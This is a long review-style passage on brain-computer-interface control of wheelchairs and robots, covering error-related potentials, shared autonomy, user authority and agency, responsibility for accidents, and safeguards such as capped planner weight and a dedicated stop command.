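Brain signals changed the robot's course within about a second. When the researchers later trained and tested the classifier on recordings of each full session, its average accuracy was 64%. Because there were only two objects, the robot would also have chosen the correct one in 64% of trials. It would have been right about 70% of the time if it had ignored the EEG, so these corrections would have made its choices slightly worse. The live classifier had less training data and performed worse than the offline one.

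The classifier's offline accuracy was almost the same, at 65%, for a separate group of seven people who watched the robot without controlling it. But in seven of their eight sessions the robot chose correctly only half the time, so switching would have helped it. The classifier still scored 59% after the researchers shuffled the labels, so the EEG may have contributed little.

Salazar-Gomez and colleagues also set a threshold that favoured switching. They weighted missed errors more heavily than false alarms because a missed error could injure someone or damage the work. That weighting makes sense if an alarm stops the robot, but if it sends the robot to the other object, a false alarm turns a correct choice into the kind of error the designer wanted to avoid.

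### Checking the correction with another ErrP

People reacted again when the robot misread their reaction and either abandoned the correct object or continued towards the wrong one. This second ErrP was about twice as large as the first, and its shape varied less between people after an unwanted switch. In the recordings, a classifier for the second ErrP was 74% accurate overall and 87% accurate in trials where the robot had started out correct. The researchers did not use it to control the robot live. Cruz did use a second ErrP in a P300 typing system, to check the letter that an automatic correction had substituted for the original.

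Checking for a second ErrP after each switch, and turning back if there is one, could benefit a wheelchair greatly because most harm from switching comes from false alarms. The chair that starts at 90% accuracy falls to 79% when it obeys every alarm. With a second check that is right 85% of the time, whether or not the switch was a mistake, its final accuracy is 93%. If the second check is no better than the first, the final accuracy is just over 90%, almost the same as without any switching.

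Even in the better case, the chair would switch doors at 25 of every 100 junctions and switch back at about 16 of those 25. These swerves would be unpleasant and might cause ErrPs. Showing the proposed change on a screen before making it would avoid the swerves, but it would add a short delay and draw the user's eyes away from the corridor.

### Finding one goal among 25

A series of ErrPs can identify one destination among many, which a single ErrP cannot do. In *Shared-control brain-computer interface for a two dimensional reaching task*, Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez had a cursor search for a target on a grid of 25 squares. About every three seconds, the cursor jumped to a neighbouring square or signalled that it had reached the target. The user only judged whether each action was right.

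The software had worked out in advance which actions were best for each possible goal. After each action, it updated its belief:

new belief in a goal ∝ old belief × [c × g + (1 − c)(1 − g)]

Here c is the probability, estimated from the EEG, that the user considered the action correct, and g is a score between 0 and 1 for how well the action suits that goal. If the cursor moves left and c is 0.2, a goal on the left with g = 0.9 gets a factor of 0.26, while a goal on the right with g = 0.1 gets 0.74. One uncertain error signal therefore raises the odds of the right goal over the left one by a factor of about 2.8. It also changes the probabilities of all the other squares, so the cursor doesn't have to visit each one. The search ended when one goal reached a probability of 90%.

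Four people each completed ten searches, five for goals the researchers set and five for goals they chose themselves, and the cursor reached every target. It took 25 actions on average for the set goals and 21 for the chosen ones, whereas random moves would have taken about 150. The classifier correctly identified about three-quarters of the good actions and about three-quarters of the bad ones.

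The information-rate formula gives similar numbers. Identifying one square in 25 takes 4.6 bits, and a yes-or-no judgement with 75% accuracy provides 0.19 bits, so the user needs about 25 judgements. The close match is partly luck, since the cursor can't always make the most informative move, but it suggests that the software wasted little of the information in the ErrPs.

The physical route was less efficient. The assigned goals were on average four squares from the start, so a direct route would have taken five actions, including the final signal. The cursor took five times as many, and the slowest participant's cursor averaged 43 actions, or 140 seconds. A wheelchair that moved a metre at a time could travel more than 20 metres to reach a door four metres away. The method would suit a wheelchair better if the search took place on a screen and the chair moved only once the software had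 identified the goal. Iturrate and colleagues suggest combining ErrPs with other brain signals, which could also shorten the search. For example, one deliberate "left" at the start would rule out much of the grid.

### Learning when to ignore an alarm

Software can also learn from experience how much weight to give an ErrP. In *Error-related potential-based shared autonomy via deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (Wang, Chen and Lin, 2022), a simulated robot searched for a target on an 11-by-11 grid. The robot could detect the target only from the same square or a neighbouring one, while the human could see the whole grid. A neural network with a memory of earlier steps received the robot's observations and the output of an ErrP classifier, and learned which way to move.

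The researchers trained the network on artificial error signals of varying accuracy. On a grid without obstacles, the robot needed an average of 51 steps with no error signal, 35 with a signal that was 70% accurate and 24 with one that was 80% accurate. Signals less than 70% accurate made little difference.

The networks also learned different policies. When error signals were at least 80% accurate, the robot changed direction as soon as it received one. At lower accuracies, it waited until its confidence was higher. A network trained on perfect signals kept reacting immediately when the researchers tested it with signals that were only 70% accurate, and needed about 40 steps, compared with about 27 for a network trained on 75% accurate signals. The same problem could occur if a wheelchair is tuned in a quiet laboratory and then used on bumpy pavement, where its detector is less accurate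 but its software still reacts immediately to every error signal.

In the test with real brain signals, seven of the 14 people with complete data fell below 70%, and the researchers left them out of the live test. The other seven averaged 77% in calibration but only 73% and 69% in the live tests on the two grids. On the open grid, the robot found the target within 60 steps in 81% of their runs, compared with 80% in simulations without an error signal, a difference of about two runs in 133. On the grid with obstacles, the figures were 85% and 69%. Wang and colleagues therefore have reasonable evidence that ErrPs help when the robot's own search is poor, but only for people whose signals are easy to classify.

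### Learning over many trips

A wheelchair could also leave its course unchanged and learn from repeated alarms. Suppose the chair always guesses the right-hand door in the morning and the user always wants the left. With the detector from the earlier example, ten such trips would produce about seven alarms, compared with two if the guess were correct. If the chair changed its default guess after five or more alarms in ten trips, it would replace a wrong default 95% of the time and a correct one only 3% of the time. A detector that is too unreliable to correct a single trip can therefore still improve the chair's later guesses, provided its false alarms are independent from trip to trip.

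Other robots have learned this way in some experiments. In a game that Achanccaray and colleagues describe, a robot chose one of three objects and the person had to guess which from the robot's gaze. ErrPs after wrong guesses changed the robot's behaviour, and correct guesses rose from 33% to 70–90% within 10 to 40 trials. In another experiment, a robot arm learned a route on a one-dimensional grid in about nine rounds of training, although the ErrP detector was only about 60% accurate.

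Learning doesn't help the user on the current trip, and the ten morning trips in the example would all begin in the wrong direction. It also depends on the user having the same goal each time. Someone who goes left on weekdays and right at weekends would produce a confusing mixture of alarms unless the software accounted for the day.

### Slowing and undoing with implanted electrodes

Implants allow milder corrections, because they can detect errors during a movement. Gontier and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with monkeys. In one, a system that detected a likely wrong selection gave the animal more time to correct it. In the other, the system set the decoded speed of a finger movement to zero whenever it detected movement away from the target. This significantly improved stopping for one of the animals. For people with implants, Even-Chen and colleagues (2018) investigated a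 detect-and-undo system, which would reverse a selection after the user's brain activity indicated an error.

Gontier and colleagues' system slows the cursor instead of stopping it. Four people with spinal cord injuries controlled a cursor through electrodes in the brain's movement area. When a classifier detected brain activity that accompanied movement away from the target, the software cut the cursor to 30% of its decoded speed, so the user could still see which way it was going and correct it. The researchers report significantly better control, though different measures improved for different participants. The method also helped in a click-and-drag game without new calibration.

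A wheelchair could use the same rule. At half a metre per second, slowing to 30% of that speed for one second puts the chair 35 centimetres behind, a delay of 0.7 seconds. Because a false alarm would delay the user so little, the designer can use a sensitive detector. However, the classifier was trained on errors that people made while steering the cursor themselves. The same brain activity may not appear when a wheelchair drives itself to the wrong door, because the user is not steering.

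### Avoiding obstacles in a simulated wheelchair

The wheelchair experiments have mostly used ErrPs to deal with obstacles that the sensors miss, such as holes in the floor, rather than to correct wrong destinations. In *Augmenting robot intelligence via EEG signals to avoid trajectory planning mistakes*, Ferracuti, Freddi and colleagues (2021) programmed a simulated wheelchair to slow down after an ErrP alarm, add a virtual obstacle of its own size to the map ahead and plan a new path around it.

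Adding a virtual obstacle to the map when an error signal is detected keeps detection separate from steering, since the planner treats the obstacle like a real one. But it would not correct a wrong destination. If the chair is wrongly heading for the right-hand door, a virtual obstacle in the way makes the planner look for another route to the same door. A designer would have to make the error signal change the planner's goal as well as its map.

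The brain signals came from an existing dataset in which six people had watched a cursor, not a wheelchair. Ferracuti and colleagues trained the classifier on one session and tested it on another, recorded weeks later. The individual results average to a sensitivity of 64% and a false-alarm rate of 19%. (The paper lists 81% as the sensitivity because it treats correct moves as the positive class.)

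When hazards are rare, these rates produce mostly false alarms. If the sensors miss an obstacle on one in 100 stretches of corridor, and the detector makes one decision per stretch, about 29 of every 30 alarms will be false. Each false alarm puts a wheelchair-sized obstacle on the map, which could block a narrow doorway.

*A human-in-the-loop approach for enhancing mobile robot navigation in presence of obstacles* (Ferracuti, Freddi and colleagues, 2022) examined where to place the virtual obstacle. In a simulated corridor with ten holes, each 20 centimetres wide, people pressed a key when a hole appeared in the centre of the camera view. The camera pointed at the floor two metres ahead, so the software placed the obstacle two metres in front of the chair. The average error was 21 centimetres when the chair drove around the holes and 30 centimetres when it drove across one from different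 directions. The planner could tolerate errors of up to 50 centimetres, but the largest were 64 and 75 centimetres.

These results came from key presses, not from brain signals. The researchers recorded EEG separately from ten healthy people and classified it offline, using a one-second window that began with a key press. The test score averaged 0.59 and ranged from 0.45 to 0.72, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the software waited for the window to end before placing the obstacle, a chair moving at half a metre per second would travel 50 centimetres in that time. The obstacle would then land another 50 centimetres too far ahead, which is the entire tolerance. To avoid this, the software would have to use the chair's position at the start of the window.

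### Is one ErrP better than three SSVEP commands?

*Real-Time Mobile Robot Obstacles Detection and Avoidance Through EEG Signals* (2025) compares this approach with deliberate control. Ten healthy people watched 200 short videos filmed from the seat of a simulated wheelchair. An arrow showed which way the chair should turn. In 80% of the videos, the chair avoided a hole or met no obstacle. In the other 20%, it ignored the arrow and drove into a hole. In another session, they looked at flickering squares that stood for steering commands.

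| | ErrP | SSVEP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single classification, range | 46.0–72.9% | 68.7–84.9% |
| Accuracy of a single classification, average | 55.7% | 76.8% |
| Task success, range | 45–71% | 32–61% |
| Task success, average | 54.8% | 45.6% |

SSVEP classification was more accurate for every participant, but nine of the ten had higher task success with ErrPs. The study concludes that the passive method works better overall because one correctly classified ErrP is enough for the robot to avoid the obstacle by itself.

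The explanation is that success required three correct SSVEP commands in a row to steer round the obstacle, but only one ErrP detection, after which the planner did the steering. The published SSVEP task results match each person's single-command accuracy cubed. For example, one participant had 75.7% accuracy, and 0.757³ is 43%, the task result published for that participant. The ErrP task results are all within two percentage points of the single-detection accuracy. The task scores therefore appear to be calculated from the classification results, rather than counts of obstacles that a wheelchair avoided.

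If one SSVEP command could also trigger the whole manoeuvre, average success would be 76.8%, compared with 54.8% for ErrPs, and SSVEP would have the higher success rate for all ten people. If the ErrP user needed three correct detections, success would fall to about 18%. The comparison shows the benefit of letting the planner carry out the manoeuvre, which a designer could also do with SSVEP, a sip or a switch. It gives no reason to think that an ErrP is the better signal for requesting the manoeuvre.

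The calculation also counts one wrong SSVEP command as a failed trial, although a real driver might repeat the command in time, and it omits the chair's swerves after false ErrP alarms. The paper gives only an overall ErrP accuracy, so we can't separate missed errors from false alarms or calculate the break-even point. If that accuracy counts all the videos equally, a detector that never raised an alarm would score 80%, higher than any participant's result.

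ErrPs could still take less effort, because the user only has to watch. The researchers estimated mental load from the strength of different brain rhythms and concluded that the passive method took less effort but held people's attention less well. The estimate is shaky, since the squares flickered at 12, 15 and 20 cycles per second and so added power to the rhythms they were measuring. People in the ErrP session also had to press a key in response to the videos, which gave the classifier its timing, but someone who can press a key at the right moment does not need an ErrP detector. Achanccaray and colleagues list the detector as online, but the paper's methods describe offline processing around those key presses.

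### Has anyone corrected a real wheelchair this way?

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have used an ErrP to correct a real wheelchair's wrong destination while a person was riding in it. Several studies have done part of this. According to Ferracuti and colleagues, Perrin and colleagues had people monitor a robotic wheelchair in 2010, both in simulation and in a real environment, and observed ErrPs when the chair made a move that kept it from its target. Drivers sat in a moving wheelchair in Cattabriga's experiment and in Bergamini's *Error-Related Potential identification during continuous control of a powered wheelchair* (2023), but both experiments were designed to identify the signal, not to steer with it. Their colleague Costaglioli had already noted that studies were lacking on algorithms that adjust a wheelchair's trajectory when a problem arises.

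Recent work has not filled the gap, since the wheelchair studies in Achanccaray and colleagues' 2026 review used simulated chairs. Soriano-Segura (2026) combines ErrPs with motor imagery to make a walking exoskeleton, a powered frame that moves the legs, safer and more reliable. An exoskeleton is closer to a wheelchair than a cursor is because it carries the user's body, but starting or stopping at the wrong time is a different error from choosing the wrong destination.

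A first test on a real wheelchair could use existing detectors, as long as a detected error only slowed the chair or prompted a question. At each junction, the chair could show its chosen door, check for an ErrP during the next second and, if it found one, ask the user whether the door was correct. The experiment would have to measure wrong turns, unnecessary questions and total travel time with and without the detector. It would also need a version in which the user could reject the door with a single deliberate command, to separate the benefit of detecting ErrPs from that of the planner.

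## How much control passes to the wheelchair

*Multiagent Copilot Approach for Shared Autonomy* (2023) points out that people who respond only through ErrPs can only allow or stop a machine's action. Someone who steers by breath, head movements or motor imagery can specify more, but slowly, and the motors constantly need a speed and a direction. The planner or its built-in assumptions, such as where the user usually goes, must supply whatever the user cannot specify in time.

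The wheelchair's authority is the share of decisions about its motion that it makes and the user cannot easily reverse. A planner that picks which side of a table to pass has little authority if the user can send the chair around the other side with one command. It has much more if it picks the wrong door and the user needs a minute of commands to get back.

### What five commands can decide

Suppose a user sends five commands, each left or right, during a 95-second drive. P2, the slowest driver in Tonin and colleagues' trial, gave commands at about this rate. Five two-way choices convey at most five bits. At P2's accuracy of 66% in his last training session, they convey less than 0.4 bits in total.

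The timing of a command also conveys information, because "left" beside a door is more specific than "left" at the start of a corridor. If a user could make each of the five commands arrive in the exact second they chose, the timing could add as much as 26 bits. P2's commands took from 4.9 to 8.7 seconds, so he had much less control over when they arrived.

Five reliable bits are enough to pick one room out of 32, but not to choose the route and speed as well. If the planner sets the chair's speed and rate of turn ten times a second, it does so 950 times in those 95 seconds, and the machine has to choose nearly all of those settings. Designers can still decide what the user's bits control. A destination menu uses them for the choice that probably matters most to the user, while a left-or-right interface uses most of them for steering.

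### Four ways to measure authority

The easiest measure is the share of time the user gives no command, which was 42% to 83% for Tonin and colleagues' drivers. This measure can be misleading even when the interface works well. When people in Xu, Wang and colleagues' *CoNav Chair* (2025) drove a powered wheelchair with a joystick and no assistance, they gave input only 61% of the time, although the wheelchair made none of the decisions.

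A second measure is how far the chair's motion departs from the user's command. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, calculate a disagreement angle between the direction the user commands and the direction the machine takes. If the user commands straight ahead, the planner's direction is 60 degrees to the right, and the software weights the two directions equally, the angle is 30 degrees. If the planner has 75% of the weight, the angle is 46 degrees.

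The angle is zero whenever the user and the planner agree, even if the planner has all the weight, and it is undefined when the user gives no command. It is also calculated from the received command, which may not be what the user intended. If a decoder misreads "left" as "right" and the planner steers the wheelchair left anyway, the angle is large even though the user gets what they wanted.

Researchers can also replace the user's commands with random ones, or with none, and see whether the chair still succeeds. Tonin and colleagues' navigation software could not complete its course with random turn commands, so the drivers' commands mattered. But the result depends heavily on the course. The same software might do well in a corridor with one exit and badly in a building with 30 rooms. The test also can't show whether a user could have corrected a mistake.

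The time and number of commands a user needs to override the machine are the closest measure of authority as defined. The average number of commands is k/(2p − 1), by the earlier formula for reversing a belief, where k is how many more correct commands than wrong ones are required and p is the user's accuracy.

The same software has far more control over P2 than over P1 when it assigns a 94% probability to the wrong door and accounts for each user's accuracy. At the 95% accuracy that P1 reached in training, k is 1, and the override takes 1.1 commands, or about 3.4 seconds. At P2's accuracy, each command changes the odds by less than a factor of two, so k is 5 and the override takes about 16 commands, or 105 seconds at his typical speed.

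To measure this in a real chair, researchers would have to send people the wrong way on purpose and time their recovery. They would also need to report the share of attempts that failed altogether alongside the average recovery time, since the user had no control in those attempts.

None of these measures shows whether the help was worth having. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, note that more aggressive assistance can raise task success while reducing the user's agency. They want researchers to report the two together, but the field has no standard way to do this.

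### An AI copilot for an EEG interface

A 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by Johannes Lee and colleagues shows why it matters what the user and the software each contribute. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes the design. Participants wore an EEG cap, and a decoder turned their brain signals into movements of a cursor or a robot arm. AI software called a copilot inferred the user's goal from those movements and helped complete them. The cursor and the arm had separate copilots, and the arm's copilot used a camera.

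Three of the four participants had no motor impairment, and the fourth was a man whose legs were paralysed by a spinal cord injury. In the cursor task, participants had to reach eight targets and hold the cursor on each for at least half a second. In the arm task, they had to move four blocks to set positions on a table.

The paralysed participant controlled the cursor 3.9 times as well with the copilot as without it, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*. The other three participants controlled it 2.1 times as well. The paralysed participant also finished the block task in about six and a half minutes with the copilot, but could not finish it without the copilot.

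A 3.9-fold gain can come from a low starting point, so it doesn't show how good the participant's final control was. It also doesn't show how much of the improved performance was his rather than the copilot's. To find out, researchers could run the same copilot on scrambled brain signals, or on signals recorded while the participant was aiming at something else. With eight equally likely targets, a copilot with no information about the user's goal would pick the right one about one time in eight. If success fell to that level, the user must have been choosing the target in the original trials, even if the copilot did most of the steering.

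This check would be even more important for the block task. A camera can show where the blocks are, and if participants were free to move them in any order, a copilot that went for the nearest block would never be wrong. UCLA Samueli and Scimex report no run with scrambled signals, so their figures measure only the combined performance of the user and the copilot.

Eduardo Fernández, a neuroengineer who was not involved in the study, called it a preliminary proof of concept in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025). He noted that it included only one patient and that the tasks did not simulate everyday activities. A misguided wheelchair also takes its user with it, whereas a misguided cursor can sit on the wrong target without doing harm.

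### What people gain by giving up control

Some users can drive only if the machine takes more control. Lee and colleagues' paralysed participant could not do the block task alone, and Tonin and colleagues' simulated drivers reached far fewer waypoints without steering assistance. Sip-and-puff users in Ezeh and colleagues' simulator had about a fifth as many collisions with probabilistic blending. The alternative to machine control is often control by another person, and Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* that relying on caregivers also limits people's independence and sense of control.

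More automation doesn't always make a wheelchair safer. Xu and colleagues compared three ways of driving along a corridor about 25 metres long that contained whiteboards and two inflatable dummies. In the autonomous mode, people selected the destination on a screen and the chair drove there. In the shared mode, they could also correct its course with the joystick. The 21 participants were 18 to 45 years old and had no impairments, and each drove the course twice in every mode.

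| | Manual | Autonomous | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in all runs | 27 | 158 | 18 |
| Average time | 92.1 seconds | 72.8 seconds | 72.5 seconds |
| Joystick input | 61% | None | 14% |
| People who preferred it | 6 | 0 | 15 |

Shared control took less time and effort than manual driving, but the difference in collisions was not statistically significant. Everyone drove in the same order, with shared control last, so practice may explain some of its advantage. The average times exclude nine runs that ended early because of a collision, five of them under shared control.

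The planner tended to take the shortest route, which brought the chair close to obstacles. People with a joystick could prevent most of the resulting collisions by intervening occasionally, but someone with a slower interface might not be able to. The autonomous chair hit something about every 19 seconds, and P2 got a command through about as often. For a user like P2, the shared mode could be much more like the autonomous one.

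Xu and colleagues' rule for dividing control would put users of slow interfaces at a disadvantage. Their software counts the control signals the user sends in a short period, k, and gives the user more weight as k rises. The paper prints the weight as 1 − eᵏ, which is negative for any positive k, so the intended formula is presumably 1 − e⁻ᵏ. One signal would then give the user 63% of the weight, two would give 86%, and none would leave everything to the planner. A joystick can send many signals in a second, but a sip-and-puff user who needs three seconds per command would often have no weight, even when they wanted to steer.

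### Feeling in control

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing events through one's own actions. To test how assistance affects it, Collier and colleagues had 24 people steer a robot arm towards an object with a joystick. The participants came from a university's research pool, and the researchers caution that the results may not apply to people with disabilities. The software combined the direction the user commanded with the direction straight to the object, and gave the second direction 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weight. After each trial, participants rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm."

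Their ratings fell as the robot's weight increased, although the arm took shorter paths. Path length and agency had a moderate correlation of 0.52, so people tended to feel more in control in trials where the arm took a longer path. In some trials with a lot of assistance, though, the arm took a nearly straight path and people still gave ratings above neutral. The calculation also treats the 120 trials as independent, although each person contributed five.

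The software always had the correct goal object, so it never steered towards the wrong one. Participants also controlled the speed, and the arm stopped when they let go of the joystick, but they still felt less in control. A wheelchair that sometimes picks the wrong door and keeps rolling when its user does nothing would probably make the user feel even less in control.

Two earlier studies that Collier and colleagues summarise did include disabled participants. Kim, Hazlett-Knudsen and colleagues had people with spinal cord injuries use a robot arm for three weeks, under either manual or autonomous control. The autonomous arm took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people with mobility impairments tended to prefer versions of a feeding robot that took more effort and left them more control.

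Argall (2016), in *Machine Learning for Shared Control with Assistive Machines*, concludes from older research that users of assistive devices overwhelmingly want to give up as little control as possible. Argall argues that a device should therefore divide control in the way its user accepts, even if another division would perform better. That seems right for a chair someone sits in all day, except where it puts other people at risk.

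Douglas and colleagues, however, found that participants generally preferred the highest level of robot autonomy. Thirty healthy adults directed robots in a simulated kitchen at three levels. At the lowest level, they drove the robot with eye-tracking commands, selected objects by looking at them and chose each action by motor imagery. At the middle level, they only had to pick a location and the robot drove there by itself. At the highest level, they chose a food or drink by motor imagery and the robot did everything else. Participants rated their sense of agency significantly worse at the lowest level, where they made the most decisions.

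*Brain-controlled assistive robots work best when they share the workload with users* (Setionago, 2026) reports success rates of 80% at the middle level of automation and 66.7% at the highest. The highest level relied on EEG alone, while the middle one also used an accurate eye tracker, so the input device may explain the gap as much as the division of control does. Setionago also writes that people felt less in control under full automation, but Douglas and colleagues say the two levels preserved agency to a similar degree.

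The quality of the interface could explain why the two groups disagree. A joystick conveys the user's intention quite accurately, so anything the machine adds moves the result away from what the user wanted. Motor imagery often fails to convey that intention, so the machine's help can bring the result closer to it. At the lowest level in the kitchen, participants also had to repeat both the eye selection and the motor-imagery command every time the robot failed to grasp something, whereas at the highest level the robot tried again by itself.

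Interviews with BCI users support this explanation. *What is it like to use a BCI?* reports that users' sense of having caused an action depended on both their mental activity and whether the output matched what they had in mind. In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces*, all seven participants felt they had only partial or low control, and they attributed some of the control to the computer.

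People with unreliable interfaces may therefore feel more in control if the machine handles the details and gets the goal right. If it gets the goal wrong, they lose both the result they wanted and the feeling of control. Preferences also differ between people using the same chair. For example, six chose manual driving over Xu and colleagues' shared mode. Erdogan and Argall (2017), in *Prediction of user preference over shared-control paradigms for a robotic wheelchair*, worked on predicting which control scheme a user would prefer. A prediction could be a sensible starting point for someone who would find it tiring to try every scheme, as long as they can switch to another.

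### Practice and responsibility

Assistance can also deprive users of practice. P1 became a reliable driver after five months of training without help from a planner. If a chair corrects every misread command without telling the user, the user may never learn which commands the interface read correctly. Argall, by contrast, describes plans to use shared control to help people with high spinal cord injuries learn to do more themselves, by shifting control between the person and the machine.

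The wheelchair trials were too short, or too focused on other questions, to show whether people who rely on assistance lose skill. How much such a loss would matter depends on the person. Someone with a stable injury may gain a lot from months of practice, but someone with ALS is losing movement anyway and might reasonably prefer to save their energy.

Responsibility for accidents also becomes less clear. Suppose the software changes a user's "stop" to "left" and the chair turns and hits someone. The user gave the right command, but the manufacturer wrote the correction rule and a clinician may have switched it on. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, recommends stating separately who sets the goals, who approves high-risk actions, who can override the system and who remains accountable. For a wheelchair, these could be four different people or companies.

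It would be unfair to hold users responsible for something they had no time to prevent. With the brain-operated stops that Rebsamen and colleagues tested, users could not avoid hitting an obstacle that appeared less than about two and a half metres ahead. The lack of a signal from the user in the seconds before a stop takes effect doesn't mean they consent to what the wheelchair is doing.

A log would help to sort out such cases if it recorded the raw signal, the command the software inferred from it, the probability of each destination and how the chair moved. If it recorded only the chair's movement, an investigator couldn't tell a user's mistake from a wrong inference. But a detailed log of someone's movements around their home is sensitive, so the user should decide who sees it.

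### Safeguards for people with few commands

Users can refuse a destination under blended control only if the planner's weight is limited. Jain and Argall's robot arm allowed the planner a weight of up to 70%, which is enough to override even an exactly opposite command. A wheelchair could keep the planner's weight below 50% when steering towards an inferred goal and leave collision avoidance to separate software that can slow or stop the chair but cannot steer it.

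The cap works only while the user is giving a command. When the commands stop, the planner alone steers the chair and can turn it back towards the door the user just rejected. To prevent this, a command that opposes the planner should suspend the planner's choice of destination for at least as long as the user needs to give another command. P2 needed an average of 21 seconds to get one correct result, so a two-second suspension would be too short for him.

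#### Low speed while the goal is uncertain

In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) conclude that a machine should help less as it becomes less certain of the user's goal, and more as the surroundings become tighter. The second conclusion follows fairly directly from their assumption that help is more valuable in tight spaces. When the goal was highly uncertain in tests with cursors and robot arms, their method finished tasks 23% faster than approaches that infer the goal first and then decide how much to help.

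When two narrow doors are side by side, the first rule reduces assistance and the second increases it. The chair can satisfy both rules by helping fully with clearance, leaving the choice of door to the user, and driving slowly enough for the user to choose. If the doors are d metres away and the user needs T seconds to get a correct command through, the speed should be no more than d/T. At two metres, the limit is 0.59 metres per second for P1, so P1 would hardly need to slow down. For P2, the limit is less than 0.1 metres per second, so it would make more sense to stop at the junction and wait for a choice.

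Slowing down is a minor inconvenience for most users. Covering the last two metres at 0.2 metres per second instead of 0.5 adds six seconds. But a chair that did this before every doorway in a familiar flat would become annoying, so it should slow down only where more than one goal remains likely.

#### Reversible moves first

A wheelchair that must act on an uncertain guess can begin with a move that is easy to undo. Turning on the spot to face the left door shows the user which goal the chair has inferred, and one opposite turn cancels it. If the chair drives through the wrong door, the user may have to reverse in a narrow space, which takes several commands on many interfaces. The chair could turn without confirmation but wait to go through the door until the user gives a command or the guess becomes highly probable.

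This works less well for people who can't easily turn their heads or have a limited view past the headrest, because they may not be able to tell which of two neighbouring doors the chair is facing. A display or a spoken "left door" should therefore accompany the turn.

#### A stop that bypasses goal inference

A stop command should go straight to the motors, so that the software cannot treat it as a slip or blend it with the planner's command. It should preferably use a different signal from steering. Douglas and colleagues used a jaw clench, detected by electrodes that pick up muscle activity, to cancel an action that the user had chosen by eye tracking and EEG. The clench could cancel an action only before the robot started, whereas a wheelchair needs a stop that also works while it is moving. Emergency switches on commercial chairs provide such a stop for people who have a spare movement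 to press one.

The software should treat a stop as evidence that it guessed the wrong goal. Otherwise the chair may set off for the same door again. Suppose users stop on 50% of wrong routes and on 10% of correct ones, for example to talk to somebody. A stop then divides the odds that the current door is the goal by five, so a probability of 94% falls to 76%. That door is still the more likely of two, but the chair should ask the user before continuing.

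#### Assistance the user can adjust

In the last part of their experiment, Collier and colleagues gave participants a dial that set the robot's share of control from 0% to 100%. It started at 50% in every trial. The average setting was at or near 50% in 54% of trials, and in two-thirds of trials the participant didn't touch the dial once the trial was under way. The researchers suspect that the starting value influenced participants and that adjusting the dial while steering was too much work.

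Adjusting the assistance is even more work for someone with few commands, because each change uses a command that could have steered the chair. Letting the user choose from a few presets before setting off would be more practical than a dial. Many people would probably keep the setting the chair arrives with, so the user and their clinician should choose that setting together after trying several.

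Software could also adjust the assistance automatically, for instance when it detects that the user is tired. In Collier and colleagues' tests, most people did not notice when the robot's share of control changed by 10 percentage points, but more than half noticed a change of 20. A chair that adapted in small steps could therefore take over much of the driving without the user noticing. Argall warns that such changes must be slow enough for the user to keep predicting what the machine will do. The chair should also announce each change and let the user refuse it.

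#### Standards

Two international standards are relevant to these safeguards. ISO 7176-14 covers the power and control systems of electric wheelchairs and scooters. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including some that carry people, but its 2014 edition excludes medical devices, a category that includes powered wheelchairs in many countries. Because a wheelchair that chooses its own destination is partly a robot, its developer has to establish early which rules apply.

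Testing the device alone also can't show whether a particular person can stop it. That requires a trial with the user in the chair, using their own interface, preferably late in the day when they are tired. The chair should head for a wrong destination without warning, at low speed, while an attendant holds a separate stop switch. The clinician can then record how far the chair travels before the user stops it, and how often they fail to stop it.
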